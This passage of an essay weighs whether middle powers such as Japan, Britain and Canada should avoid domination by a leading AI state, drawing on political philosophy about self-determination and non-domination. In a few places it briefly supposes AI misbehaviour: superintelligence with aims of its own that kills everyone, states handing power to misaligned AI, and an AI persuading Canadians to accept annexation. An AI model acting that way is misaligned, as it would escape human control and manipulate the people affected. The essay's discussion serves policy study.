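# Is It Good to Stop a Leading AI State from Overpowering the Middle Powers?

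## What the question asks

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Countries such as Japan, Britain, Canada and the members of the European Union mostly use what those companies make. If AI keeps improving quickly, the country that leads in it could become far richer and far better armed than its own allies. Governments and research institutes have written a good deal about how middle powers like these might avoid that. They have written much less about whether avoiding it would be good for people everywhere, and not just for those countries.

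Noetra, a Japanese project with funding from 44 companies and organisations, is developing AI for robots, factories, hospitals and energy systems. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes Noetra as a promising start that is still vulnerable to US government decisions, because its planned computing cluster will run on about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many at work as Japan has. Japan is one of the world's richest democracies, yet it already has to plan around what these two governments decide. If the US or China now gets AI that does most scientific, commercial and military work better than people can, and Japan doesn't, would that be bad? If so, who would it be bad for, and which part of it would be bad?

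### The terms

The *leading AI state* is the state whose companies or agencies have the most capable AI. Most people who write about this mean the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, while Germany, Japan and France had very little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. (Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry gives figures of 59, 35 and 8, apparently from a later version of the same list, with the countries in the same order.) China may yet take the lead. The question would stay the same, but some of the arguments would carry different weight because the leader would be a one-party state.

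*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, so a model drops out of the category once better ones appear. How much a country loses by lacking frontier AI depends on how good the alternatives are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Japan would hardly notice lacking the best model if the premium were small. If the premium is large and progress is fast, the world splits into countries that have frontier AI and countries that don't.

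*Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. It is hypothetical, and much of the argument about middle powers depends on what would happen if one country achieved it. The Trump administration has started to use "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, as Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* notes, so an American official who uses the term may not mean AI this capable.

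A *middle power* is a state with real economic, diplomatic or supply-chain weight that is neither the United States nor China. Chatham House, a London research institute, defines middle powers in AI as the countries that can't compete with those two but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. It isn't always clear which countries qualify. Kazakhstan has only about 21 million people, but it also has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and in the summer of 2026 it joined both the American-led group on AI supply chains and China's rival organisation. One analyst calls countries with that kind of influence "swing countries", Business Standard reports.

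A middle power also doesn't have to be a democracy. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier AI models. Australia and Canada signed it, as did Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which aren't democracies. Britain didn't sign. The question in its present form comes from Davidson's 2026 post, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* Davidson, by contrast, has in mind liberal democracies with some influence over AI, and names Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI improves very fast, typically because AI does the work of improving it.

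It matters which middle powers are meant. If strong middle powers are good because they keep democracy going, that is a reason to want a strong Japan but not a strong UAE. A UAE that takes no orders from Washington gives its rulers freedom, but not necessarily its people. A commenter under Davidson's post complained that "middle power" lumps together countries in very different positions, such as Iran, which leans on Russia and China but quarrels with them; France, which has its own army and its own language model; and India, which has a large economy and no single patron. That seems right, so claims about "the middle powers" often need checking country by country.

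### Three ways to get trounced

"Trounced" could mean that a country falls behind, that it comes to depend on the leader, or that the leader takes it over. People who worry about one of these often start talking about another, though the reasons to worry about each are different.

A country is in *relative decline* when its share of world output and power shrinks, even if nobody in it gets poorer. In the version of Davidson's essay published in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where he works, the United States might come to produce 99% of the world's output while people elsewhere are "very rich absolutely" and live free of American interference. Suppose, in round figures for illustration, that the world produces 100 units today, of which the United States produces 26 and Britain 3. Every country outside the United States then doubles its output, while the American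 economy grows until it makes up 99% of the total. The rest of the world goes from 74 units to 148, so the United States must produce 14,652, more than 560 times what it produces now. Britain produces 6. If its population hasn't changed, the average Briton is twice as rich, but Britain's share of the world economy has fallen from 3% to about 0.04%.

If Parliament still makes the laws and nobody threatens the country, this Britain has declined enormously, but nobody has subjugated it. Something has to hold the strong state back, though, and in Davidson's example it is a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack other countries. Without it, the country with 0.04% is free only as long as the state with 99% doesn't want to interfere.

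*Dependence* means that a country needs AI or protection that another state can withdraw at will. In June 2026 the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best AI models, then restored it. America's allies remained dependent because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

A country can depend on another and do well out of it. Chatham House presents the UAE as a state that, from a position of strength, gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and a great deal of investment. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, whom Chatham House quotes as saying that there is "no such thing as happy vassalage", would presumably object. The UAE may have made a good bargain if dependence is bad only when the other side exploits it. But if living at another's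 discretion is bad in itself, the bargain has a drawback that the amount of investment doesn't reflect.

Dependence also comes in degrees, because the leading state may depend in turn on some middle powers and not on others. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography machines that print chips, along with optics, wafers and memory that American technology firms can't do without. If the United States cut off Japan's access to AI, it might lose Japanese materials. In an interview that Reed published, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, describes a modest hope that a country holding a bottleneck in the supply chain gets at least "some minimal mutual dependency."

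*Subjection* means that a country loses control of its own affairs through force or the threat of it. The plainest case is conquest, but subjection also includes a government taking orders because it expects an attack if it refuses. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (January 2026) describes the American president's "open threats against NATO ally Denmark", which would once have sounded far-fetched between allies. A country that withstands such threats isn't yet subjected. The worry about AI is that a state with a large enough lead could make threats that no country withstands.

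There's an awkward case between the last two. Imagine that Britain's hospitals, banks and armed forces all run on American AI, and that Washington gets Britain to rewrite a law by hinting that it might switch the AI off. No one has used or threatened force, so by the definitions above this is dependence, which the stronger state has exploited. Brookings describes this kind of case when it warns that relying on foreign AI can leave a country formally sovereign while it loses practical control. The British might well see little difference between this and subjection. Still, a country in that position can refuse and accept the consequences, at least while they fall short of collapse. It makes sense to reserve the word "subjection" for demands backed by an army.

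Someone can consistently want Japan to stay free without caring what share of world output it has. So even a good argument that subjection is terrible gives no reason by itself to stop relative decline. One would have to add that decline leads to subjection, which is a claim about how states behave.

### Where the question comes from

In most of his post, Tom Davidson argued that middle powers should keep as much leverage as they can while AI advances, and use it to make sure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. Near the end he asked whether this would be good. Davidson lives in Britain, and he said that this biases him and that he doesn't want his country to become "a supplicant to the US". He then offered what he called a brainstorm of pros and cons "from a more impartial perspective".

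Davidson lists six arguments for strong middle powers. If the United States dominates the world and its political system fails, the failure is global. Many middle-power democracies look sturdier than the American one, so stronger middle powers may mean more democracy. Middle powers would want the United States to remain a free-market democracy, since they want several AI companies competing for their business and expect a democratic America to be a better ally. More independent countries can try more political and legal systems, which should help show how to govern a society with very advanced AI. Middle powers might press the United States and China to pause or slow reckless AI development. And states that have to bargain with one another tend to appeal to norms that others can share, which moves their agreements towards their better values. He also raises four worries. A world with several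 powers is more likely to go to war. Competition can drive states to race for a dangerous technology, or to hand power to misaligned AI (AI whose goals aren't the ones its makers intended). Some weapons, such as biological ones, favour the attacker, and harm from them is harder to prevent when more states are strong. Lastly, making the middle powers aware of superintelligence could bring it about sooner.

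Davidson's list of considerations is good, but it has some odd features. All six points in favour are about effects on the world at large. They don't include the arguments that the Japanese have a claim to govern themselves or that it's unfair for one country to take nearly everything, though most people in a middle power would probably raise these first. The list also omits how well people would live under one dominant state. And most of the benefits require countries with real power. The free, comfortable Britain with 0.04% of world output could try out new laws, but it would be a poor backstop if American democracy failed, and nobody would have to listen when it asked for a pause. So Davidson's personal worry is about becoming a supplicant, but his impartial case mostly depends on middle powers not declining very far.

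Some replies to Davidson's post questioned the framing. One commenter thought there was a decent chance that misaligned or misused superintelligence would kill everyone before the United States could dominate the middle powers, which would be much worse. Another doubted that a state would be the winner, because the AI would be in charge if it had its own aims, and otherwise whichever group it answered to would be. This commenter thought an AI loyal to all Americans and nobody else was very unlikely. The second objection has some force. A company or a handful of officials may get ahead rather than the United States as a whole, and ordinary Americans could then be in much the same position as the Japanese. But the companies that now lead are subject to American law and police, and foreign governments have already had to deal with Washington over access to the models, so treating the state as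 the unit is a fair approximation for now.

Carney (2026) had raised the same worry some months earlier in *Davos 2026*, a speech he gave as Canadian prime minister at the World Economic Forum on 20 January. He told middle powers that they must act together, "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He said that countries bargaining alone with a dominant power compete to be the most accommodating, and called this "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He mentioned AI only briefly, hoping that democracies working together wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the giant cloud-computing companies). Within weeks, ECFR's *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, applied the speech to AI and proposed that the EU set up a club of AI middle powers.

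Carney spoke as the leader of a middle power, and Canada's interest is evident throughout the speech. He also argued that a world of national fortresses would be poorer and more fragile, and that middle powers should judge allies and rivals by the same standards. He meant these claims to hold for anyone. An opponent of his position could start from his concession that American dominance helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and other things that benefited many countries.

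### What "good" means here

Something has *instrumental value* if it is good only because of what it brings about, as money is. Other things are good for their own sake, and people disagree about whether a country's self-government is one of them. If an American administration could run Japan exactly as well as the Japanese do, with the same incomes, health and private freedoms, for as long as anyone can foresee, someone who values Japanese self-government purely as a means would have nothing to regret, but someone who values it for its own sake would think the Japanese had lost something. The distinction affects how much weight to give evidence about consequences. If strong middle powers are good because they prevent disasters, then finding out that they cause wars counts heavily against them. If self-government is good in itself, it remains so despite that finding, although avoiding the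 wars may matter more.

What is good for one country can also differ from what is good impartially, where everyone's interests count equally wherever they live. Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and the EU together hold less than a tenth of the world's people. Adding India brings the share to more than a quarter, so the impartial answer depends partly on which countries count as middle powers. A deal that gets Britain better access to American AI could do nothing for Nigeria, or leave it worse off. A Briton can still value national self-government impartially if she wants it for every people in the same position, including those Britain might like to push around, rather than for Britain alone. Most of us also think a prime minister may put her own citizens first, within limits. So it could be right for a British government to fight against falling behind even if its success did nothing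 for the world as a whole.

Finally, whether a goal is good is separate from whether anyone can reach it. Chatham House concludes that complete technological independence is out of reach for most countries, and Brookings that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole of AI. Those are reasons to aim lower, but they don't show that a world in which Japan was overpowered would be just as good as one in which it wasn't. A good goal may also have no acceptable means. Davidson suggests that middle powers might have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. One commenter agreed that the United States has become much less trustworthy and could imagine the plan going well, but still thought it far too likely to end in chaos. Davidson's last point against the middle powers, that alerting them could bring superintelligence sooner,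 is also an objection to the means. It wouldn't apply if the middle powers stayed strong without being alerted.

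## The case from self-government

People usually object to foreign rule on practical grounds, because foreign rulers know a country less well than its own people do, care about it less and tend to take things from it. These objections would not apply to a leading AI state that governed Japan as well as the Japanese do. Anyone who thinks that such a state would still wrong the Japanese has to explain why foreign rule is wrong even when the country is governed well.

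Philosophers have two main answers. One is that a people has a claim to *self-determination*, which means living under institutions that its members share in and can accept as their own. The other is *non-domination*, the idea that people aren't free while someone has unchecked power over them, even someone who leaves them alone. The two principles apply differently in practice. Conquering Canada and then making every Canadian a full citizen would mainly violate self-determination. If a state could conquer Canada at any time but never did, it would violate only non-domination.

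### A benign annexation

Suppose the United States annexes Canada. American AI disables the Canadian forces' communications overnight, nobody dies, and in the morning the government in Ottawa takes orders from Washington. Incomes don't change. Canadians keep their courts, hospitals, newspapers and churches, and the new rulers respect their civil rights at least as well as the old ones did. In one version, Canadians can't vote in American elections, and in another they become full citizens and make up about a ninth of the enlarged country's population.

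Michael Walzer would say that the Canadians have lost the process by which they were deciding what kind of country to have. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), he defended his book *Just and Unjust Wars* against four critics who thought it put the rights of states above the rights of people. He replied that he wanted to protect the political community that usually underlies a state. He argued that this community's claim to protection comes from individuals, who have a right to belong to a community with its own history and to develop, together with its other members, political institutions that reflect the culture handed down to them.

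In Walzer's best-known example, which is imaginary, revolutionaries in Algeria promise a secular democracy, but a brutal military and religious regime emerges, one with deep roots in Algerian history. Sweden has a chemical that, once in the water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat. It would wipe out their political and religious culture, leave them with no sense of loss, and enable them to build a state that respects civil liberties and treats women as equals. Walzer assumes that Swedish social democracy is much better, but he is still certain that the Swedes shouldn't use the chemical. If he is right, the objection can't be about violence or unhappiness, because the chemical would hurt nobody and the Algerians wouldn't mind afterwards.

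The example is an imperfect test because the chemical rewrites people's minds. Most of us would object to slipping it to a single Algerian, so our reaction may have nothing to do with communities. Walzer's discussion of Nicaragua is more realistic and more useful. The Sandinista rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and won in the summer of 1979. In between, they bargained with other groups to widen their support, and had to commit to the sort of regime they would set up. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut this bargaining short, and the rescuers and whichever faction they favored would have created the new government. Walzer thinks this would have violated each Nicaraguan's right to live in "a civil society of a Nicaraguan sort". The annexed Canadians are in a similar position, because even if they have the same hospitals as before, Washington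 now decides whether to keep those hospitals.

One part of Walzer's view fits AI badly. He bases the ban on invasion on the expectation that citizens will resist, and he says that if none of them come forward, the invasion is a lesser crime than aggression, or no crime at all. This makes some sense between ordinary armies, since people who don't fight may not mind very much. But people whose army has stopped working overnight may hate the invader and see no point in fighting. Taken literally, the view makes an annexation less criminal the more overwhelming the invader is, which can't be right. It's better to ask whether the Canadians want the annexation. (Walzer accepts that if a clear majority welcomed the invaders, it would be odd to accuse them of a crime.)

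In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls's first principle for international relations is that peoples are free and independent and that other peoples must respect this. The principle covers liberal democracies and also what he calls "decent" peoples, who lack full democracy but respect basic human rights, consult their members and don't attack others. In his account, peoples have a proper self-respect that comes from their history and achievements, and they expect others to recognise them as equals. The annexation takes that standing from the Canadians, because the United States now administers them instead of making treaties with them.

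The philosopher Anna Stilz comes closest to explaining why good government isn't enough. In an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she argued that a state can have just institutions and still lack the right to rule. It must also represent its subjects' "shared political will", meaning a widely held intention to associate politically with one another and to support common institutions. People who share such a will can disagree about nearly every law, as long as they can see the state as theirs and not as a "hostile, dominating, or alien power". Her opponents are functionalists, who think that governing justly is enough to give a state the right to govern. If that were so, she asks, why couldn't a just state extend its borders by extending its rule? A functionalist can object to a violent conquest, but the annexation of Canada involved no violence.

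Stilz, in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, also writes of people's "maker" interests, their interest in taking part in shared political projects that they value. Massimo Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, gives an example of such an interest from family life. He and his wife decide together how to raise their children. A stranger who forced a decision on them would wrong him even if it was the one he preferred, because it matters to him that he and his wife decide. In the same way, a Canadian who had always wanted American tax rates could still object to Washington imposing them. Renzo limits the claim to groups that are reasonably just, so a couple who beat their children couldn't appeal to it.

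Renzo distinguishes annexation from colonialism, which he thinks has a further wrong of its own. He thinks Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was an annexation because Russia claims to have made Crimea fully part of itself. By that standard, the Canadians without a vote look more like a colony, and the Canadians with full citizenship are more like Crimea. Both have lost collective control over their future.

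But our reactions to such a strange case may not be reliable. Renzo reports the philosopher Laura Valentini's view that colonialism was wrong only because of the crimes colonisers typically committed. A sceptic could add that nearly every foreign conquest we know of involved killing and theft, so we may be unable to imagine one without them, even when the story rules them out. Renzo replies that a colonial power couldn't answer its subjects' objection just by giving up murder and exploitation, because it would still have taken a decision that belonged to them. That seems right, but it doesn't show how serious the remaining complaint is.

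The alienation might also fade. If the annexed Canadians' grandchildren come to feel as American as anyone in Ohio, nobody will be alienated any more. Stilz can still condemn what the annexation did to the first generation, but her argument gives little reason to undo it later. Someone who takes a very long view might then count the loss as two or three unhappy generations. A sufficiently persuasive AI could shorten even this by talking most Canadians into welcoming their new rulers within a month. This would be like Walzer's chemical, and to object to it Stilz would have to say that acceptance counts only when people come to it by themselves. She has good grounds for saying so, since she values self-determination for the sake of people's autonomy.

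Another question is why *Canada* is the unit that gets to decide. Stilz says that willingness to cooperate politically makes a group a people, even without a shared culture. David Miller objects that Kantian theories like hers tacitly rely on political identities that they claim to do without. The Canadian case supports him to some extent. Canada and the United States have rather similar institutions, so a large part of why Canadians want to govern themselves with one another and not with Americans is surely that they think of themselves as Canadians. This doesn't defeat the claim to self-determination, but it does mean that the claim rests partly on a feeling of belonging that outsiders don't share and may find arbitrary.

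### A power that nobody uses

The leading AI state may never need to annex another country, but Philip Pettit's argument in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* would still apply to it. The argument belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy (unrelated to the American party), which bases its idea of freedom on the difference between a free citizen and a slave.

Pettit starts from the idea of *arbitrary* power. Somebody has arbitrary power over one of your choices if they can interfere in it on purpose, without your permission or control. They might remove an option, penalize it, or deceive you about it, for instance by bluffing. In the extreme case, they can interfere without opposition or any loss to themselves. If anybody has this power over you, you are not free in the choice, even if they never use it. Nathan Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, gives the example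 of a slave whose master treats him well. The master may always act in the slave's interest, but nothing forces him to, so the slave's good treatment depends on the master's mood.

Pettit limits this kind of protection to basic liberties such as speech, religion, association, work and property, since nobody could have it in everything they do. To judge whether people have enough protection in these liberties, he uses the "eyeball test", which you pass if you can look others in the eye without reason to fear or defer to them because of what they could do to you.

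Pettit then considers who is doing the protecting. A benevolent colonial government might guard its subjects from one another so well that they all pass the eyeball test among themselves. But it still has unchecked power over every one of them. It treats them well only because it wants to, and they couldn't stop it if it changed its mind. To be free, they would have to control it. Pettit's condition is that the government acts on terms that all the citizens join in imposing on it. This doesn't require that each citizen get the laws he wants, and simple majority rule isn't enough, since a majority can treat a permanent minority much as a colonial governor would. When the condition is met, citizens can put a defeat down to "tough luck" and don't have to suspect a hostile will behind it.

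Pettit's view has different implications for the annexation of Canada than Walzer's or Stilz's. Canadians would plainly be under another's arbitrary power if they had no votes, but they might not be if they had votes, good courts and real protection against being outvoted eight to one on everything. If that arrangement worked well enough, Pettit would have little to object to once it was in place, while Stilz would still ask whether Canadians accepted it as their own.

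The last step extends the argument from persons to peoples. When citizens control a state that acts for them, a stronger state that can interfere in its decisions also has power over those citizens, because they no longer fully control their own government. For Pettit, one state's domination of another matters only because of what it does to the citizens' freedom. Peoples, like persons, can claim protection only for a limited range of choices, which he calls their *sovereign liberties*. These don't include attacking neighbours or using up shared fish stocks. His test for peoples is whether their representatives can talk straight with each other, without anyone having to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". Davidson also used the word "supplicant" to describe what he didn't want Britain to become.

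Suppose the United States could shut down Britain's armed forces and power grid within an hour, at no risk to itself, but is friendly and makes no threats. The British cabinet discusses a tax on American AI companies. Somebody asks how the United States might react, and the cabinet decides on a smaller tax or a study, though no American has said anything about it. Pettit would say that the British don't control their government in the way they think they do, even though their country would look free to a visitor.

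Dorothea Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016) identifies three separate harms in cases like this. The group has fewer choices. Uncertainty leads it to try to please the stronger party, as when a country drops a plan for free health care because it expects the powerful to disapprove. And its members lose their standing, since the stronger state doesn't have to take their arguments seriously. People can suffer these harms as a group even when each of them can make reliable plans for his own life. Pettit thinks the loss of standing is the most important of the three.

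Suppose everyone knew for certain that the United States would never interfere. The British cabinet would pass whatever tax it liked and nobody would try to please Washington, so only the loss of standing would remain. A republican would call this loss serious, because none of us would agree to be a slave even if the master was sure to be kind. But a slave is also somebody's property, can't leave, and is at his master's mercy in every part of his life. The comparison has less force without these features. If no British person's life went any differently, in fact or in expectation, the loss would be real but fairly small, and it certainly seems smaller than a famine or a war.

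In practice, however, an unchecked power always comes with some risk that somebody will use it, and that risk makes weaker states cautious. American administrations change every four or eight years, and nobody can be certain what a government will want in 2060. The argument from non-domination is most convincing when it's considered together with this risk and the caution it produces.

### Which governments can make the claim

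Middle powers include the United Arab Emirates as well as Canada. Do its rulers have a right that Washington should leave them alone?

Walzer thinks ordinary oppression doesn't justify a foreign invasion, even though it may justify a revolution. Outsiders, he argues, know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge it, so they must presume some "fit" between the community and its government. The presumption no longer holds when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its people, when a subject nation is in active revolt, or when another foreign power has already intervened in a civil war.

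Charles Beitz, one of Walzer's four critics, rejected this in his 1979 book *Political Theory and International Relations*. He argued that a state's claim to autonomy derives from justice to persons. If a government treats people unjustly, it can't demand that others respect its independence for its own sake, though there may be practical reasons not to invade. This objection clearly counts against the Emirates' claim to independence and, less obviously, weakens Canada's. If independence matters only because it supports just institutions, and the United States would govern Canadians just as justly, then Canadians could object only to how the annexation took place. Anyone who thinks a bloodless, just annexation would still wrong the Canadians must deny that autonomy rests only on justice to persons, unless justice itself includes letting people decide together.

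Walzer reports another argument from Beitz, that states depend on each other too much to be treated as separate arenas of political life. Walzer answered that states are relatively self-enclosed, though none has ever been perfectly so. AI weakens this answer, because a country that runs its courts and hospitals on foreign AI systems isn't very self-enclosed. Still, growing foreign influence over Canadian life doesn't imply that Canadians have less interest in deciding how to live, though it may make doing so harder.

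Beitz (2009), in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, returned to the dispute and took collective self-determination to be the central value in Walzer's view. But he found "fit" hard to pin down, which is a real problem. In some places it is what outsiders should presume, in others it is the standard a government has to meet, and in others it can exist even when the government is illegitimate. Walzer's evidence that a surviving regime has some support is that soldiers and policemen come from families, villages and classes, and won't fight for long for a government that nobody backs. An AI police force has no such ties, so a ruler who had one could stay in power for decades with no fit at all, and outsiders would have less reason to give him the benefit of the doubt.

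Pettit takes a middle position. According to Gädeke, he thinks every people has a claim against outside domination, but only *representative* states can make that claim in their own name, because they speak for their people. A government without democratic procedures may count as representative in a weaker sense if it is effective and doesn't oppress anyone. Pettit says it would be "madness" to treat the independence of an oppressive or ineffective state as an ideal, since dominating such a state may leave its people freer overall.

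Gädeke disagrees. She imagines a small country, A, ruled by a brutal dictator, with a far more powerful neighbour, B. Young rebels overthrow the dictator and try to set up a free state. If B can still impose its will, they can build only a state that B will tolerate. So even under the dictator, B's power took away the people's ability to make the state their own. She calls this ability their "constitutive power", and because all peoples have it, she concludes that all states, including tyrannies, have a claim against domination.

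Gädeke also asks who would decide that dominating a tyranny does more good than harm. If the stronger state decides by itself, it is already exercising unchecked power. This is a good reply to any leading AI state that offers to look after the Emirates for the sake of their citizens. It doesn't rule out every intervention, because Gädeke accepts that interference can be justified within shared institutions that hold the stronger party to account. Her claim about constitutive power is weaker, because it assumes that people can still protest and might one day take their state back. If a dictator's AI makes revolt impossible, keeping his state independent doesn't protect any power that belongs to its people.

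Self-determination has further limits, even for countries with good governments. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong*, a critique of the theory Stilz sets out in her book *Territorial Sovereignty*, argues that self-determination would at most protect a legitimate state when it wrongs its own citizens, and never when it violates the rights of outsiders. A middle power that used AI to develop engineered diseases couldn't invoke self-determination to rule out outside interference. Stilz also told Morales-Gálvez that the risk of civil war or large-scale abuse can override claims to self-determination, although overridden claims don't disappear. She extends the claim to minorities as well, if they are persistently alienated and able to run just institutions on a territory. If Canada uses the argument against Washington, it should also be willing to hear it from Quebec or the Cree.

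### Equal power or a global state

Wood thinks there are only two possible checks on a state's power. Either states are roughly equal in power, so that each can defend itself, or a global state protects the weak from the strong. Nobody expects Canada to equal the United States, and strengthening Canada wouldn't create a global state. So if Wood is right, strengthening the middle powers can't free them from unchecked power.

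He doesn't think equal power would work anyway. If countries all had fixed defences that are no use for attack, like the forts in mountain passes that were once proposed, they would still have aircraft and tanks, and might be more willing to send these abroad with their homes secure. Much cyber-defence research is just as useful for attack. Rich states could still bully poor ones by threatening to withhold trade or investment. To make countries equal in size, somebody would have to break up the big ones, including those whose people love them, which would itself be domination on a huge scale.

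Wood also rejects a voluntary league of states like the one Kant proposed. Its members can leave at will and can't coerce each other, so each relies on the goodwill of the rest, even if they all behave perfectly. That leaves a global state, which Wood would limit to commanding the armed forces, protecting each state's rights and preventing extreme poverty. It would leave other matters to its members, who could challenge its decisions in courts and open forums. He suggests it might begin with countries that already trust each other, such as NATO's members, and grow as their neighbours asked to join.

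The dilemma is less strict than it looks. Wood himself says that people escape domination when nobody can interfere with them *without penalty*, and a country can penalize a stronger one without being its equal. It can inflict heavy losses on an invader, have allies who will retaliate, or be the only supplier of something the stronger state needs, as the makers of chip equipment in Europe and Japan are. Pettit, too, expects weaker states to defend their rights by combining against stronger ones.

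Wood would answer that the penalty isn't guaranteed, because allies can desert and suppliers can lose their monopoly. But it wouldn't be guaranteed under a global state either, which protects Canada only as long as its judges and soldiers do their duty. Wood's answer to who watches the watchmen is "those being watched", meaning that the members contest decisions they find arbitrary. If the members can restrain a global state that commands the world's armies, then pressure from a group of middle powers should do something to restrain the United States. It makes more sense to think of non-domination as a matter of degree, which middle powers can have more or less of in a world without equality or a global government.

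A large enough lead would bring the dilemma back, though. If American AI could defeat everyone else's combined forces, no alliance could do much to penalize the United States. A global state would be no stronger than such an alliance unless the Americans handed their AI over to it. The remaining checks would be ones the United States had accepted, such as a treaty, a constitutional rule or AI built to refuse conquest. These would remove its arbitrary power only if it couldn't undo them at will.

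The global state also has a drawback that Wood says little about. A people might escape domination by giving up some self-determination. Canadians, for example, are about half a percent of the world's people. A government that answered to everyone might not dominate them, but they would have very little part in making it, and many might never see it as theirs. Wood's model is the founding of the United States, and he admits that the American states ended up with less autonomy than they began with.

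### Compared with nuclear weapons

The United States has been able to destroy almost any small country since the 1950s. Costa Rica has no army and could not stop it. If being subject to such power is enough to make people unfree, then Costa Ricans have been unfree since then, and it is unclear what AI would add.

Advanced AI would probably make interference easier than nuclear weapons do. A threat to use a nuclear weapon to make a country change its tax law would hardly be credible, because everyone knows that carrying it out would kill a great many people for a small gain, turn other countries against the attacker and perhaps start a larger war. In Pettit's terms, such interference has a high cost. Advanced AI might let a state interfere more precisely and with less harm to itself, for example by stopping a port for a day, reading the cabinet's messages or ruining one politician. The attacker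 could keep some of this interference secret.

Domination by a leading AI state would also cover a wider range of choices. Wood notes that domination can be narrow, like an employer's power at work, or can cover everything, like a master's power over a slave. A nuclear superpower can forbid a small state to do a few things the superpower cares about intensely, such as hosting an enemy's missiles. But it has never been able to run that state from a distance, because doing so takes officials, soldiers and informers, who are expensive and sometimes disobey. If AI could do their work, a leading state could control a foreign country in far more detail.

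This would be a change of degree for Costa Rica, though possibly a big one, but it might be closer to a change of kind for France. France has nuclear weapons and can make any attack on it ruinous. If AI could find its submarines or stop its missiles, France would lose the ability to punish a superpower. Canada and Japan have no nuclear weapons, but they could lose much of what their large economies and alliances now give them.

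An ideal can be sound even though the world already falls short of it, and Pettit says that his ideals are fairly utopian. But Costa Ricans have, by most accounts, lived well under a neighbour that could destroy them, which suggests that unchecked power doesn't always ruin lives. Costa Rica also shows that the argument applies to small countries as well as middle powers. If it's bad for the United States to have unchecked power over France, it's bad for France to have it over a smaller country, and small countries could remain just as exposed even if the middle powers kept up with America.

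### Decline, dependence and subjection

Subjection is the clearest wrong on every account given here except perhaps Beitz's, where the judgment would depend on how justly the new rulers governed. A country that takes orders under threat of attack has lost its self-determination and is under another country's arbitrary power.

Dependence is harder to object to on grounds of self-government. Walzer says he doesn't mean to rule out all economic or diplomatic pressure between states, and people can regard their government as their own even when it buys its AI abroad. So the objection comes mainly from views like Pettit's. Someone could reply that the United States doesn't interfere with Britain when it stops selling it AI, any more than a baker interferes with you when he shuts his shop. That reply works if there are other bakers, but a baker with the only bread in town can make you do a lot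 of things by threatening to close. Both Pettit and Wood count threats to withhold aid or investment as forms of domination. On this view, Britain's dependence is worse the harder it would be for Britain to manage with the next best AI.

The terms of dependence also matter. Pettit doesn't object to constraints that a state chooses to accept in a treaty. If Britain had a contract for access that Washington couldn't cancel at will, it might rely completely on American AI and still speak frankly. The Emirates' bargain could be acceptable on the same condition.

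If Britain were too weak to resist an American attack, it would also be dependent on the United States, even if the United States didn't threaten it. Britain would need American restraint, which Washington could withdraw at any time.

Relative decline isn't a wrong of this kind. The Britain with 0.04% of world output keeps its self-determination, and nobody dominates it, as long as something reliably restrains the stronger state. Wood thinks that without an authority above states, any difference in power lets the stronger dominate the weaker. So self-government gives Britain a reason to avoid declining very far until such protection exists. After that, objecting to its small share of world output requires a different argument.

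## The case from fairness between states

In the example of the free Britain with 0.04% of world output, the average American goes from producing less than twice as much as the average Briton to about 500 times as much, if neither population changes. Many Britons would call this unfair, even though they'd be richer than before. Whether they'd be right depends on what free countries owe one another. Philosophers have argued about that for some fifty years, mostly in reply to John Rawls.

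### Rawls's cut-off point

Rawls's *difference principle* permits economic inequalities within a country only if they benefit the worst-off. He asked for much less between peoples. In *The Law of Peoples*, richer peoples have a *duty of assistance* to "burdened" societies, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources that decent institutions need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) stresses that this duty ends once every people can run decent institutions, even if some are still far richer than others. The help needn't be mainly money, since Rawls thought a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and institutions.

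Rawls defended the cut-off with an example. Two peoples are equal in wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the industrial people for the benefit of the pastoral one, and a principle that aimed at equality would require that tax for as long as the gap lasted. In *Critical Notice*, a long review of Rawls's book, Tan (2001) explains that the worry is about penalising societies for sound policies to compensate others for careless ones.

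Britain and Japan look a little like the pastoral people, since they could have put more money into AI ten years ago. But Tan observes that the example relies on a distinction between inequality that people choose and inequality that comes from their circumstances. No British government could have chosen to have a home market as large as America's, and a Japanese child born this year hasn't chosen anything. Rawls also extends his tolerance to some undemocratic peoples, whose members can end up poor because of decisions they had no part in.

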